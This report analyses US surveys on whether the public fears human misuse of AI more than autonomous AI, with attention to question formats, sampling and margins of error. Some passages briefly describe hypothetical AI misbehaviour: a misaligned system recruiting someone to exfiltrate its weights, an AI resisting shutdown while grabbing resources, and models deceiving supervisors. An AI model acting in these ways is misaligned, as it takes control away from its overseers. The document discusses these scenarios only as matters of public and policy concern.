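# What surveys show about whether the public fears human misuse or autonomous AI

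## The two fears and the ways polls measure them

Surveys find considerable public worry about harm from artificial intelligence (AI). People can use AI to hurt others, or an AI system can cause harm on its own that nobody intended. Pollsters, most of them American, have begun to ask which of the two the public fears more. Their results allow at least three readings: that people fear human misuse more, that autonomous AI frightens much of the public in its own right, and that the answer depends mostly on how pollsters ask the question. Choosing between these readings requires care in defining the two fears and in judging what each kind of survey question can reveal.

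### Misuse and autonomous harm

Misuse is harm that people do by using AI as a tool. It ranges from everyday crimes, such as a fraudster cloning a relative's voice and phoning to ask for money, to catastrophes, such as a group building a biological weapon with AI's help. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with nominees from more than 30 countries on its advisory panel, puts both under "malicious use", along with cyberattacks. It has ample documentation of the scams, but how much AI would help someone make a bioweapon is harder to establish.

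Autonomous harm is harm that an AI system causes by acting on its own, without any person intending the result. In an everyday case, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) deletes a company's customer records while tidying its files. The catastrophic case is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. According to Bengio and colleagues, some experts think this could end in human extinction, while others find that implausible.

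Autonomous harm can come from a system that works against its developers or from one that makes a mistake. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), defines misalignment as a system knowingly causing harm that its developer did not want, and a mistake as a system causing harm without knowing what its actions will lead to. In the paper's example of a mistake, an agent running a power grid overloads a line that needs maintenance and causes an outage. Ordinary testing does much to prevent mistakes but far less to prevent misalignment. Survey questions seldom make this distinction, so a respondent who worries about AI "acting on its own" may have either in mind.

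### Cases that fit neither cleanly

Suppose a company releases a barely tested system because a rival is about to release one too, and the system then hurts people. Nobody wanted the harm, so it counts as autonomous harm by the definition above. But people decided to release the system, and a respondent who blames them could reasonably tell a pollster that humans are the problem. Bengio and colleagues describe this kind of pressure on firms to spend less on safeguards. Potentially many respondents might reason this way, since 74% of American adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey from September.

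A government that hands its decisions to AI is harder to classify, because the case may involve neither a criminal nor a machine that breaks its instructions. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control by degrees, and without any AI system gaining it. Officials who no longer understand how their own agency decides who gets a pension have lost some control, even if the software works as its seller promised. One citizen might describe the result as AI taking over, while another might call it misuse of AI by the state against the public.

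Some cases involve both misuse and autonomous harm. A criminal might release an agent with orders to steal, and the agent might then copy itself, pick its own targets and keep going after its owner is jailed. One could count what the criminal intended as misuse and what the agent added as autonomous harm, but people answering a phone poll can't be expected to separate the two. Shah and colleagues imagine the reverse case, in which a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to smuggle out a copy of it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review that sorts AI dangers by who or what bears responsibility, also allows for cases in which misuse leads to misalignment.

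Many of the dangers people name could come from either human misuse or autonomous AI. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a catalogue of AI risks, points out that skill at breaking into computers is dangerous both in a criminal's hands and in a misaligned system, so a person who fears "AI cyberattacks" could mean either. Experts also combine the two fears. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to reconstruct arguments from a well-known technology podcast, and one conclusion it draws from the computer scientist Yann LeCun's remarks dismisses rogue superintelligence and AI-made bioweapons together. When a pollster combines the two fears in one question, known as a bundled question, nobody can tell which fear the answer refers to.

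### Four kinds of question

A forced-choice question makes respondents pick one of two or more stated options. Quinnipiac used this format in September 2026, when 52% said they were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% said they were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. No other format makes each respondent rank the two dangers outright, but the answers don't show how strongly people fear either one. Someone terrified of both dangers may give the same answer as someone mildly bothered by both. A forced choice can also hide people in the middle. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of the survey literature, cites a British government survey in which 28% of adults saw more risks than benefits in AI, 14% saw more benefits, and 43%, the largest group, thought the two were equal. Without that third option, many of the 43%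 would have had to pick a side, and the public would have looked more decided than it was.

Pollsters using separate ratings ask respondents how worried they are about each danger in turn. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Such a rating measures how widespread one fear is, and another fear can be just as widespread. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) shows this kind of overlap on another topic. In that survey, 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it will have valuable ones. The two figures add up to 121%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both. Similarly, a majority who fear misuse and a majority who fear autonomous AI can be largely the same people. Toplines, the published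 results for the whole sample, do not show how far the groups overlap. Readers need crosstabs, which split the results by group or by another answer, to see that.

Agree-or-disagree ratings have a further weakness. Some people tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content, which raises the apparent level of fear. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), an experiment on how descriptions of AI affect readers, measured worry about loss of control with this kind of rating. Researchers can check for agreement bias by adding an opposite statement. The experiment includes such a pair on medicine. One statement is that human doctors will still manage treatment better than AI systems in 10 to 20 years, and the other is that AI systems will be as good or better. Anyone who agrees with both is probably agreeing out of habit.

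Pollsters also ask whether AI could end the human race, usually without specifying how. These extinction questions often make headlines. In the September Quinnipiac survey, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Many of them surely fear autonomous AI, but a respondent worried that terrorists could use AI to design a plague would give the same answer.

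Open questions avoid suggesting answers to respondents, who reply in their own words before the pollster sorts the replies. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) found that two thirds of Americans did not trust AI to be safe. A leading reason they gave in their own words was that it gets things wrong, a concern far removed from bioweapons or runaway machines. Such answers are good evidence of what comes to mind first, but people may also fear things they don't mention. Few householders would mention fire when talking about their homes, yet most insure against it. Sorting the answers also takes judgement. If someone writes "they will use it to control us", a coder has to decide who "they" are.

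Policy questions measure the two fears indirectly, by asking what people want done. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report on an October survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. This could reflect fear of autonomous AI, but about as many gave the same importance to protecting workers, and most did so for the environment and the economy, so respondents may simply rate many goals as important. Framing, meaning the wording, reasons and context that a question puts around an issue, can also obscure the motive. The AI Policy Institute (2026), an American think tank, asked about a programme in which government experts test advanced models before release, and described the tests as checking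 whether models could help with cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. These are all dangers of misuse, but someone who worries that a model might escape its makers' control could also support the programme, and their answer would look the same. Policy questions are therefore better evidence of what the public would accept from a government than of which fear motivates that support.

### Who answers, and how far to trust the number

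In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Quinnipiac University Poll gets one by random digit dialling, in which a computer generates telephone numbers and interviewers ring them, so nobody can volunteer. Online surveys can also use probability samples. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults about AI on a randomly recruited online panel. An opt-in panel, by contrast, is a pool of volunteers who take online surveys, usually for small rewards. The 5,154 adults in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) came from a nonrandom commercial online sample with quotas to get the right numbers by age, race, gender and region. Dreksler and colleagues could classify recruitment in 112 studies of AI opinion. Only 18% of these used probability samples, and 43% recruited people online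 without quotas or adjustments.

Pollsters of both kinds then weight their results. If college graduates make up half the sample but 35% of the population, each graduate's answer counts as 0.7 of a person and everyone else's as 1.3. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2024) weights its adult samples to census figures for region, gender, age, education and race, and CBS News (2026) weights its surveys by the polling firm YouGov in much the same way.

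Weighting can correct only for traits the pollster has measured, which is a concern in surveys about AI. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that 58% of Americans with computer science or programming experience supported developing AI, against 31% of those without. If people who volunteer for online surveys are more skilled with computers than others of the same age and schooling, the sample will overrepresent support for AI even after weighting. Rutgers also weighted by internet use, which should remove some of this bias.

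The margin of error expresses how far a result might stray from the true figure through the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give some answer, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With *p* at one half and 1,001 respondents, the formula gives a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points, and Fox News (2026) reports 3 points for a survey of 1,001 registered voters. The margin shrinks slowly as samples grow. The Pew Research Center (2026) reports 1.6 points for 5,119 adults, where the formula alone would give 1.4. Weighting probably explains most of the difference, because it reduces a sample's precision to that of a somewhat smaller sample. Statisticians call this the design effect.

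The published margin of error applies to a single percentage. Comparing two fears means measuring the gap between two percentages, which is less certain. If two answers to the same question draw 45% each in a random sample of 1,000, the margin on the gap is about 6 points. A subgroup of 250 people has a margin of about 6 points on a single percentage, so a small difference between young men and young women, for example, is usually not meaningful. For an opt-in panel, the calculation also assumes that the weighted volunteers behave like a random sample. No margin covers the effects of question wording or order, as Fox News warns.

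Poll results also depend on who is surveyed. Some pollsters interview all adults, some only registered voters, and some only likely voters, identified through screening questions, as Ballotpedia's *Quinnipiac University Poll* describes. Likely voters are on average older and better educated than adults in general. Zhang and Dafoe found that 57% of college graduates supported developing AI, compared with 29% of people with no schooling beyond high school. Two polls can therefore differ by several points even if nobody's opinion has changed. Surveying all adults is better for a question about the public, though a candidate may care more about likely voters.

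### Which policies answer which fear

If fears shape what people want from government, people with different fears should favor different policies. Shah and colleagues sort risks by which actor has bad intent because stopping a bad human takes different measures from restraining a bad AI system.

Three policies now being debated aim mainly at misuse. Export controls keep advanced chips away from foreign adversaries. Security against theft stops criminals and spies from copying a model and running it without its safeguards. Liability for harmful use makes someone pay when AI helps cause damage, which gives companies and users a reason to prevent it.

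Preventing autonomous harm requires measures that would make sense even if every user were honest. These include mandatory off switches, a rule against building a very powerful system until its developer can show that it will stay under control, and outright bans on systems more powerful than today's.

Testing before release and independent safety standards address both fears, since the same examiners can check whether a model will explain how to culture a pathogen and whether it deceives its supervisors. Support for them is high (in the September Quinnipiac survey, 86% favored independent standards even if they slowed development), but only support for policies with a narrower aim can show which of the two fears people hold.

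Even those are imperfect. Security that stops people from stealing a model also makes it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere. A ban on more powerful systems would keep them from criminals too, and a respondent may favour export controls because of rivalry with China rather than fear of AI. Preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control can also conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for making AI follow human intentions plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what its users want may also help users who want to cause harm.

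### From AI in general to the two fears

For most of the short history of AI polling, nobody asked the public to compare the two dangers. Dreksler and colleagues examined about 1,800 questions from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023, and most of the questions concerned AI in general. Zhang and Dafoe's survey of 2,000 American adults in June 2018 was among the most thorough of the period. It found that 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it, while 82% agreed that AI or robots need careful management, a question taken from a 2017 European survey. The survey covered both fears, but separately. When respondents rated thirteen problems for governments and companies to manage, the highest-rated were AI-assisted surveillance, fake content online, cyberattacks and data privacy, most of them forms of misuse. In a separate question, 12% expected machines that outperform people at nearly all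 work to be "extremely bad", with human extinction as a possible result. The two sets of answers use different scales, so they do not show which fear was greater. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still concentrated on general matters such as trust, jobs and whether AI does more harm than good. Quinnipiac did not ask its direct question about humans and autonomous agents until September, and direct comparisons of this kind are still rare.

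## The case that people fear human misuse more

The best evidence that people fear misuse more comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026, because respondents had to compare the two dangers directly. Interviewers asked American adults which concerned them more, and 52% chose AI "being used by humans to do harm to humanity", while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity, and 12% gave no opinion. Among those who chose one of the two dangers, 61% chose misuse.

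The comparison is fair in an important respect, because both options describe harm to humanity and so differ mainly in who causes it, not in how severe it is. Quinnipiac published the results on 30 September and, according to its release, the poll followed "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". If the news influenced any respondents, it probably made them more likely to choose the option about AI agents than the one about human misuse.

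Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. His conclusion is stronger than the survey supports, because a forced-choice question shows how many people rank misuse first but not how strongly they feel.

Most of the poll's other questions measured the general mood about AI, which was pessimistic. Some 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% expected the opposite, much as in March. Some 91% said it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, including 74% who said it was very important. Respondents favoured independent safety standards by 86% to 9%. When Quinnipiac offered four options on how fast American companies should go, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. People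 could have given any of these answers because they feared human misuse or because they feared autonomous AI.

In the poll, 38% of adults were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival and 35% were somewhat concerned, a total of 73%. Yet only 33% picked autonomous agents as the greater danger in the forced choice. Even if everyone who picked agents or declined to choose was concerned about survival, about a quarter of all adults must have been concerned about survival and still ranked misuse first. Some of them may expect people to cause extinction by misusing AI. Others may fear that AI could end the human race on its own but think that harm by people is more likely. Only the first group would be evidence that people fear misuse more even when the harm is extinction, and the poll can't separate the two groups.

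### Whether the gap could be chance

A lead of 19 points looks large, but it has a margin of error of its own. To calculate it, give each respondent a score of 1 for choosing misuse, −1 for choosing agents and 0 for anything else. The average score is the gap between the two shares. Its standard error, which measures how far a sample result typically strays from the true figure, is

√((*p*₁ + *p*₂ − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²) / *n*),

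where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares and *n* is the number of respondents.

Quinnipiac's national polls of adults earlier in 2026 indicate the likely sample size. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that the March poll on AI had 1,397 respondents and a margin of error of 3.3 points. In May, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) interviewed 1,316 adults, with a margin of 3.4 points including the design effect. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 2.7 points. Squaring the ratio of 3.4 to 2.7 gives a design effect of about 1.6, so the May poll provided about as much information as a simple random sample of 830 adults.

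If the September poll had the same effective sample size as the May poll, 830, the standard error of misuse's 19-point lead would be √((0.52 + 0.33 − 0.19²) / 830), or about 3.1 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 6.1 points, so the true lead would plausibly be between 13 and 25 points. Using the March sample instead gives almost the same range. With the same design effect, the lead would fall within the margin of error only if Quinnipiac had interviewed fewer than about 140 people. Even if all of the 12% without an opinion had chosen autonomous agents, misuse would still have led by 52% to 45%.

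So chance is not a serious explanation. Misunderstanding is a better one, because a fairly small amount would be enough. If a little under one in five of those who chose misuse were really blaming companies that rush out unsafe systems, which counts as autonomous harm, reclassifying their answers would make the two fears equally common. Probably fewer were, since "used by humans to do harm" suggests deliberate harm, but only a follow-up question about what people had in mind could settle it.

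### Separate ratings give the same order

People who fear both dangers equally still have to pick one in a forced choice, and they may pick whichever sounds more familiar. The CBS News poll, published on 18 September 2026, avoids this problem with a separate question about each danger. A large majority of Americans worried about AI models acting on their own, but even more worried that people would use the models to do harm.

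The agreement between the two polls matters because they differ in format and in how they recruit respondents. YouGov, which polls for CBS, uses an online panel. The same flaw is therefore unlikely to have skewed both results in the same direction. However, the polls came out within two weeks of each other, so they show opinion at only one point in time.

In one poll, more than half of the public worried about AI acting on its own, but in the other, only a third ranked it as the greater danger. If both polls describe the same public, at least one adult in six worries about autonomous AI without ranking it first. Many of these people presumably think human misuse is the greater danger.

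The CBS result is weaker evidence about the size of the gap between the two fears. Misuse comes out ahead if more people worry only about misuse than only about autonomous AI, even if both groups are small.

CBS News also reported that Americans were optimistic about scientific advances from AI and wanted to slow its development but not stop it. This fits a view of AI as a powerful tool whose effects depend on who uses it, which would give people a reason to fear misuse more. But people could want slower development for other reasons, such as giving engineers time to make autonomous systems safe.

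### Sixteen concerns in one survey

Neither September poll shows which kinds of misuse people have in mind, but an earlier survey is more specific. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes how Clearer Thinking, a website about psychology and reasoning, recruited 403 people through an online platform in October 2025. Participants rated sixteen concerns about AI, shown one at a time in random order, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned").

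The three highest-rated concerns were all things that people do with AI. Misinformation came first, then scams and the manipulation of individuals, then surveillance and repression by authoritarian powers. Job losses came fourth, concentration of power fifth and autonomous weapons sixth. Gradually handing over decisions to AI, a form of loss of control, came seventh. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans in every domain and gains the power to shape civilisation, came thirteenth, below plagiarism and people passing off AI's work as their own. Only low-quality content, relationships with AI and the possible suffering of AI systems ranked lower.

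Much of this ranking is uncertain, because the confidence intervals of neighbouring concerns often overlap. But the intervals of the top three do not overlap with those of any concern ranked fifth or lower. Checking for overlap is a cautious test here, because the same people rated every item and their answers to any two concerns had an average correlation of 0.48. At that correlation, if ratings of both items vary about equally, the standard error of a difference is about 28% smaller than for two separate groups of the same size.

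The top three concerns have a reliable but fairly small lead. *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M.'s shorter account of the study, calls them "substantially more worrying" than the rest. The longer report calls the distinction "meaningful (albeit small)", which seems more accurate. Every concern except AI suffering averaged above 2, or "somewhat concerned", so even superintelligence, in thirteenth place, worried the typical participant to some degree.

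People who worried about one of the AI risks also tended to worry about the others. A factor analysis, which looks for common causes behind many answers, found one dominant factor that accounted for about half of the variation across all sixteen concerns. Each person probably has a general level of worry about AI, with misuse on average a little above that level and superintelligence a little below it. This counts against the idea that the public is divided into people who fear criminals and people who fear machines.

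The ranking does not seem to come from one political party or age group. None of the top three concerns had a notable correlation with any trait in the study, including age, education and political views. Worry about superintelligence rose slightly with spirituality (a correlation of 0.20). Weak relationships can go undetected in a sample of 403 online volunteers, but a strong partisan divide over scams or misinformation would probably have shown up.

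The study's main weakness as a comparison of the two fears is that the concerns it listed differ in more than who does the harm. Scams already happen, and the definition participants read for them gave the example of a caller faking a familiar voice, while the definition of superintelligence began with "the hypothetical scenario". People may have rated scams higher because scams are real. The list included no equally concrete autonomous harm, such as an agent that empties someone's bank account by mistake. It also left out biological weapons, the most frightening form of misuse.

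Scale alone does not explain the ranking, though. Authoritarian control, whose definition included suppressing freedom "on a massive scale", came third. Secret use of AI, such as a student submitting a machine-written essay, is also deliberate, but it came twelfth. Participants seem to have responded to how serious and how real a harm was, as well as to who was behind it. Quinnipiac's question better separates who is behind a harm from how serious it is, since both of its options concern harm to humanity.

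People may have rated superintelligence low because a one-sentence definition cannot explain why anyone would fear it. In an experiment within the study, 200 randomly chosen participants saw only the short definitions, and 203 also read longer descriptions with examples. In the longer description of superintelligence, a system told to make as much money as possible might seize the planet's resources and stop anyone from switching it off, which could end all life on earth.

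Average concern across the sixteen items was 0.14 points higher in the group that read the longer descriptions, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Travis M. suggests that participants may already have had stable views, since 74% reported at least moderate knowledge of AI. But the average can hide a change in a single item. If the longer text had raised worry about superintelligence by a full point and changed nothing else, the average would have risen by only 0.06. The longer text also mentioned that one person in control of a superintelligence might control the world, so a higher rating for superintelligence could have reflected fear of misuse.

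### What Pew's list can and cannot show

A much larger survey points in the same direction but has a more basic limitation. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 5,410 adults in August 2024, using a panel that the Pew Research Center recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. Between August and October, it also surveyed 1,013 experts living in the United States, drawn from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Both groups rated their concern about seven possible problems. The table gives the share of each group who were extremely or very concerned. Some expert figures are less exact because the Pew Research Center describes them in words.

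| Concern | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI being used to impersonate people | 78% | about two thirds |
| AI misusing people's personal information | 70% | about 60% |
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| People not understanding what AI can do | 58% | about half or more |
| AI leading to less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| AI leading to job loss | 56% | 25% |
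| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |

The public was most concerned about impersonation, with 49% of adults extremely concerned about it, compared with 40% for personal information and 28% for job loss. The margin of error for a single percentage was 1.6 points, so these differences are not due to chance. Experts were less worried than the public about impersonation and most worried about inaccurate information, which can arise without anyone intending harm.

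Pew's list has no item on AI acting on its own or escaping human control, so its figures cannot show that people fear misuse more than autonomous harm. Only the impersonation item is clearly about misuse. The item on personal information probably is too, although the phrase "misused by AI" doesn't specify whether a person or a program does the misusing. The other five items are mostly side effects of ordinary AI use. The survey shows only that the public worries more about deliberate deception than about these side effects.

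In the same survey, Pew asked about the next 20 years, and 40% of adults thought it extremely or very likely that AI would think on its own. Another 24% thought it somewhat likely. Most of the public was therefore open to the idea two years before Quinnipiac asked its question. This helps to rule out one explanation for the September 2026 results, that people fear misuse more only because they think machines will never have minds of their own. Some 35% also told Pew it was extremely or very likely that AI would cause major harm to humans, but the question did not specify who or what would be responsible.

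### Why people might put misuse first

People most likely fear misuse more because it is familiar. Most people know that criminals lie and governments spy, and they dealt with fraudsters long before AI, so they can easily imagine the same people with better tools. To fear an autonomous system, they have to believe that a machine could do serious harm without anyone wanting it to, and fewer people have seen that happen. Misuse also took most of the top places in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 ratings, so the concern predates the current generation of AI systems.

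People fear that misuse will harm society as well as themselves. In the Clearer Thinking study, 55% of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, but only 35% about its effects on their own lives. 43% worried more about society than about themselves, while 2.4% worried more about themselves. The questions covered AI in general, but the answers are consistent with the high ratings for misinformation and authoritarian control, which damage public life more than any one person's savings.

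People may fear misuse more because they have seen more of it. If so, an autonomous agent that did visible damage could change the ranking. Under this explanation, the current ranking is weaker evidence of lasting attitudes than it would be if it came from a settled belief that machines only do what people tell them.

### The third who chose autonomous agents

Although 33% is the second-largest share, it represents close to 90 million American adults, and politicians regularly pay attention to smaller groups. These adults consider autonomous agents a greater danger than criminals, terrorists and governments using AI.

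The objection is right about the size of the group, but misuse is still the more common fear, by a clear 19 points. The objection does count against a stronger claim that people sometimes draw from such polls, that the public cares about misuse *instead of* autonomous AI. The 33% includes only those who rank agents first. It leaves out everyone who fears agents but fears human misuse slightly more, and the CBS poll suggests that there are many of them.

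The October survey by the Associated Press and NORC also suggests that the second-ranked fear is large. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. This is only indirect evidence of fear. But even if every adult who did not prioritise human control had chosen misuse in the Quinnipiac poll, most of the 52% who chose misuse would still have wanted the government to prioritise human control.

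## The case that fear of autonomous AI is widespread in its own right

People who fear criminals using AI more than AI acting on its own may still be very afraid of the latter, so ranking the two fears doesn't show how many people hold each one. When pollsters asked about the danger of autonomous AI without comparing it to misuse, most Americans told CBS News that they worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and 73% told Quinnipiac University Poll that they were concerned about a threat to human survival.

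To show that fear of autonomous AI is widespread in its own right, surveys would have to show that the worry is more than a reaction to one month's news and that it is about AI acting on its own. There is fairly good evidence that the worry lasts, but much weaker evidence about what people are afraid of.

### Extinction worry since 2023

The longest record comes from YouGov, which has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI could cause "the end of the human race". It surveyed 20,810 adults in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and a smaller sample that November (YouGov, 2023). The figure for late 2024 appears in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, and its wording and dates fit YouGov's series. YouGov published two figures for 2025 (YouGov, 2025) and one for spring 2026 (YouGov, 2026).

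| Interviews | Sample | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | – | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | – | – | 37% |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 18% | 27% | 45% |

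The dip is too large to be chance. The weights in YouGov's April 2026 survey average 1 and have a standard deviation of 0.809, which gives an approximate design effect of 1 + 0.809², or about 1.65. This agrees with the 3.8-point margin of error that YouGov reports. If the design effect was the same in every wave, the 10-point fall between April 2023 and late 2024 has a margin of error of about 4 points. The 6-point rise between March and June 2025 only just exceeds its margin of about 5 points, assuming the March sample was of similar size. The further 2-point rise by April 2026 could easily be noise.

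The dip therefore rules out steady growth. Concern rose nine points between December 2024 and April 2026, but it was almost the same in April 2026 as in April 2023. Although the unsure share rose from 13% to 18% over those three years, this doesn't hide a trend, because about 54% of people who gave an opinion were concerned at both dates.

The series does show that concern about AI ending the human race has persisted. More than a third of the public expressed some concern in every wave, which is a lot of people for such an extreme outcome. But concern didn't reach half of all adults in any of these six waves, so the claim that a majority holds this fear depends on other pollsters' questions.

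The waves are also not perfectly comparable. The later ones covered adult citizens instead of all adults. In April 2026 the extinction question came last of the 30 that YouGov published, after respondents had rated their concern about up to ten other possible harms from AI. Even a few minutes of thinking about harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs might make people gloomier. If the 2023 surveys didn't ask about other harms first, the recovery since 2024 could be slightly smaller than it looks, but the dip would not be.

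By September 2026, worry about AI ending humanity had become much more political. It rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. If liberals make up about a quarter of adults and moderates held steady, this would raise the national figure by four or five points to around half, the highest level so far. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), also from September, found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

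President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI down, so some liberals may be expressing opposition to him as well as worry about AI, and some conservatives may be understating their worry. It is hard to say how much of the 61% this accounts for, but it makes the newest figures a slightly less reliable measure of fear than those from 2023, when liberals and conservatives gave nearly the same answer.

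### Two polls from September 2026

The news organisation Politico got a higher figure than YouGov by asking about risk. Its pollster, the London firm Public First, surveyed 2,064 adults online between 13 and 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% considered it "almost certain" that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These add up to the 63% cited in most accounts of the poll.

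People who saw a moderate risk make up a large part of that total, and "moderate" could mean a 5% chance to one person and a 40% chance to another. Without this group, 37% remain, which is still well above the 22% who saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore (2026) in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. The partisan gap was also narrower than in YouGov's data. About 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk. The "almost certain" group was split evenly between the two.

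The belief does not always override other goals. In the same poll, 48% said AI was already good enough and development should pause, while 31% wanted to continue because of the benefits. At least 15% of adults therefore saw a moderate or greater risk to humanity but did not choose a pause. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's finding that respondents were split on whether slowing down is acceptable if the country might fall behind. Public First did its interviews within days of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, publicly calling for a slowdown, so the 63% may reflect unusual anxiety that week. About half of respondents thought that AI leaders who issue such warnings believe them, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

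The October poll by the Associated Press and NORC used a stronger method and covered a different question, the importance of human control over AI. NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from its probability panel between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Roughly 8 in 10 gave human control high importance. Labow reports that the shares were similar among Democrats and Republicans, whereas the political gap on the extinction question is widening.

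Many respondents also rated other goals highly, but human control got high ratings from more of them. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that only about half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. A habit of calling everything important can't explain the gap of close to 30 points between human control and innovation, because it would have raised both figures.

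In the same poll, 64% of adults said that AI was developing too fast, 27% that the pace was about right and 8% that it was too slow. The share saying "too fast" was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans, and people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60. This is weaker evidence for a fear of autonomous AI than it may seem. The view isn't new, since 63% had said "too quickly" in February, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). People can also object to the speed of AI for almost any reason, and one answer can reflect several worries. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press, put job losses first, picturing self-driving trucks running day and night, but he also brought up *The Terminator*, a film in which machines set out to kill everybody.

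### How people imagine the end

None of these extinction questions states how AI would destroy humanity. They make AI the subject of the sentence, as in "AI will cause the end", but people talk about weapons in the same way, so the wording doesn't show that respondents imagine a machine acting alone. In 2023, YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction, and 70% of Americans thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. Presumably almost all of them imagined people launching the weapons. Someone who says that AI could end the human race may likewise be thinking of it as a terrible thing for a government or a terrorist to have.

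AI came seventh of the nine causes in that survey. Some 44% considered it at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, against 67% for world war and 62% for an act of God. Only a global inability to have children (36%) and an alien invasion (25%) came lower. Since a quarter of the public considered even an alien invasion at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, part of AI's 44% probably reflects people's readiness to say that anything might happen.

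A more recent survey makes it doubtful that the answers are specific to AI. In March 2026, YouGov asked about the possibility that a technology would end the human race, without naming one, and 41% were concerned. This figure should be at least as high as the one for AI, since technology includes AI as well as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. Yet it was four points lower than the AI figure from a few days or weeks later, a difference that could be chance. Perhaps most people who heard "a technology" thought of AI. Or perhaps respondents feel a similar general dread in both cases and attach it to whatever the pollster mentions. Either way, it's risky to assume that respondents had a detailed scenario in mind.

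In Quinnipiac's forced choice, 39% of people who picked one of the two dangers picked autonomous agents. If the 45% of adults who worried about extinction in April 2026 divided the same way, roughly 18% of adults would be worried mainly about AI ending humanity by itself. That is far below the majorities reported in headlines, but the true share could well be higher, because people who expect extinction may be more inclined than others to imagine machines taking over, and because many people fear both routes.

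In the same YouGov survey, only 14% of respondents expected AI ten years from now to be better than professionals at running a business, while 44% expected it to be worse. An AI system that overpowers humanity would presumably need to be able to run a business, so some of the people worried about extinction must be thinking more than a decade ahead. Others may be picturing something that doesn't require a very capable machine, such as a military system that makes a catastrophic error, or people who use a mediocre AI to do something terrible.

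Concern about AI ending humanity is higher among people who use AI often or say they know a great deal about it, which is evidence against the idea that the worry comes mostly from films and fades with experience. In 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned, compared with 37% of people who never used them. In late 2024, concern was 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 13 points above the public as a whole. Frequent users are probably younger and follow AI news more closely, so using AI may not be what worries them.

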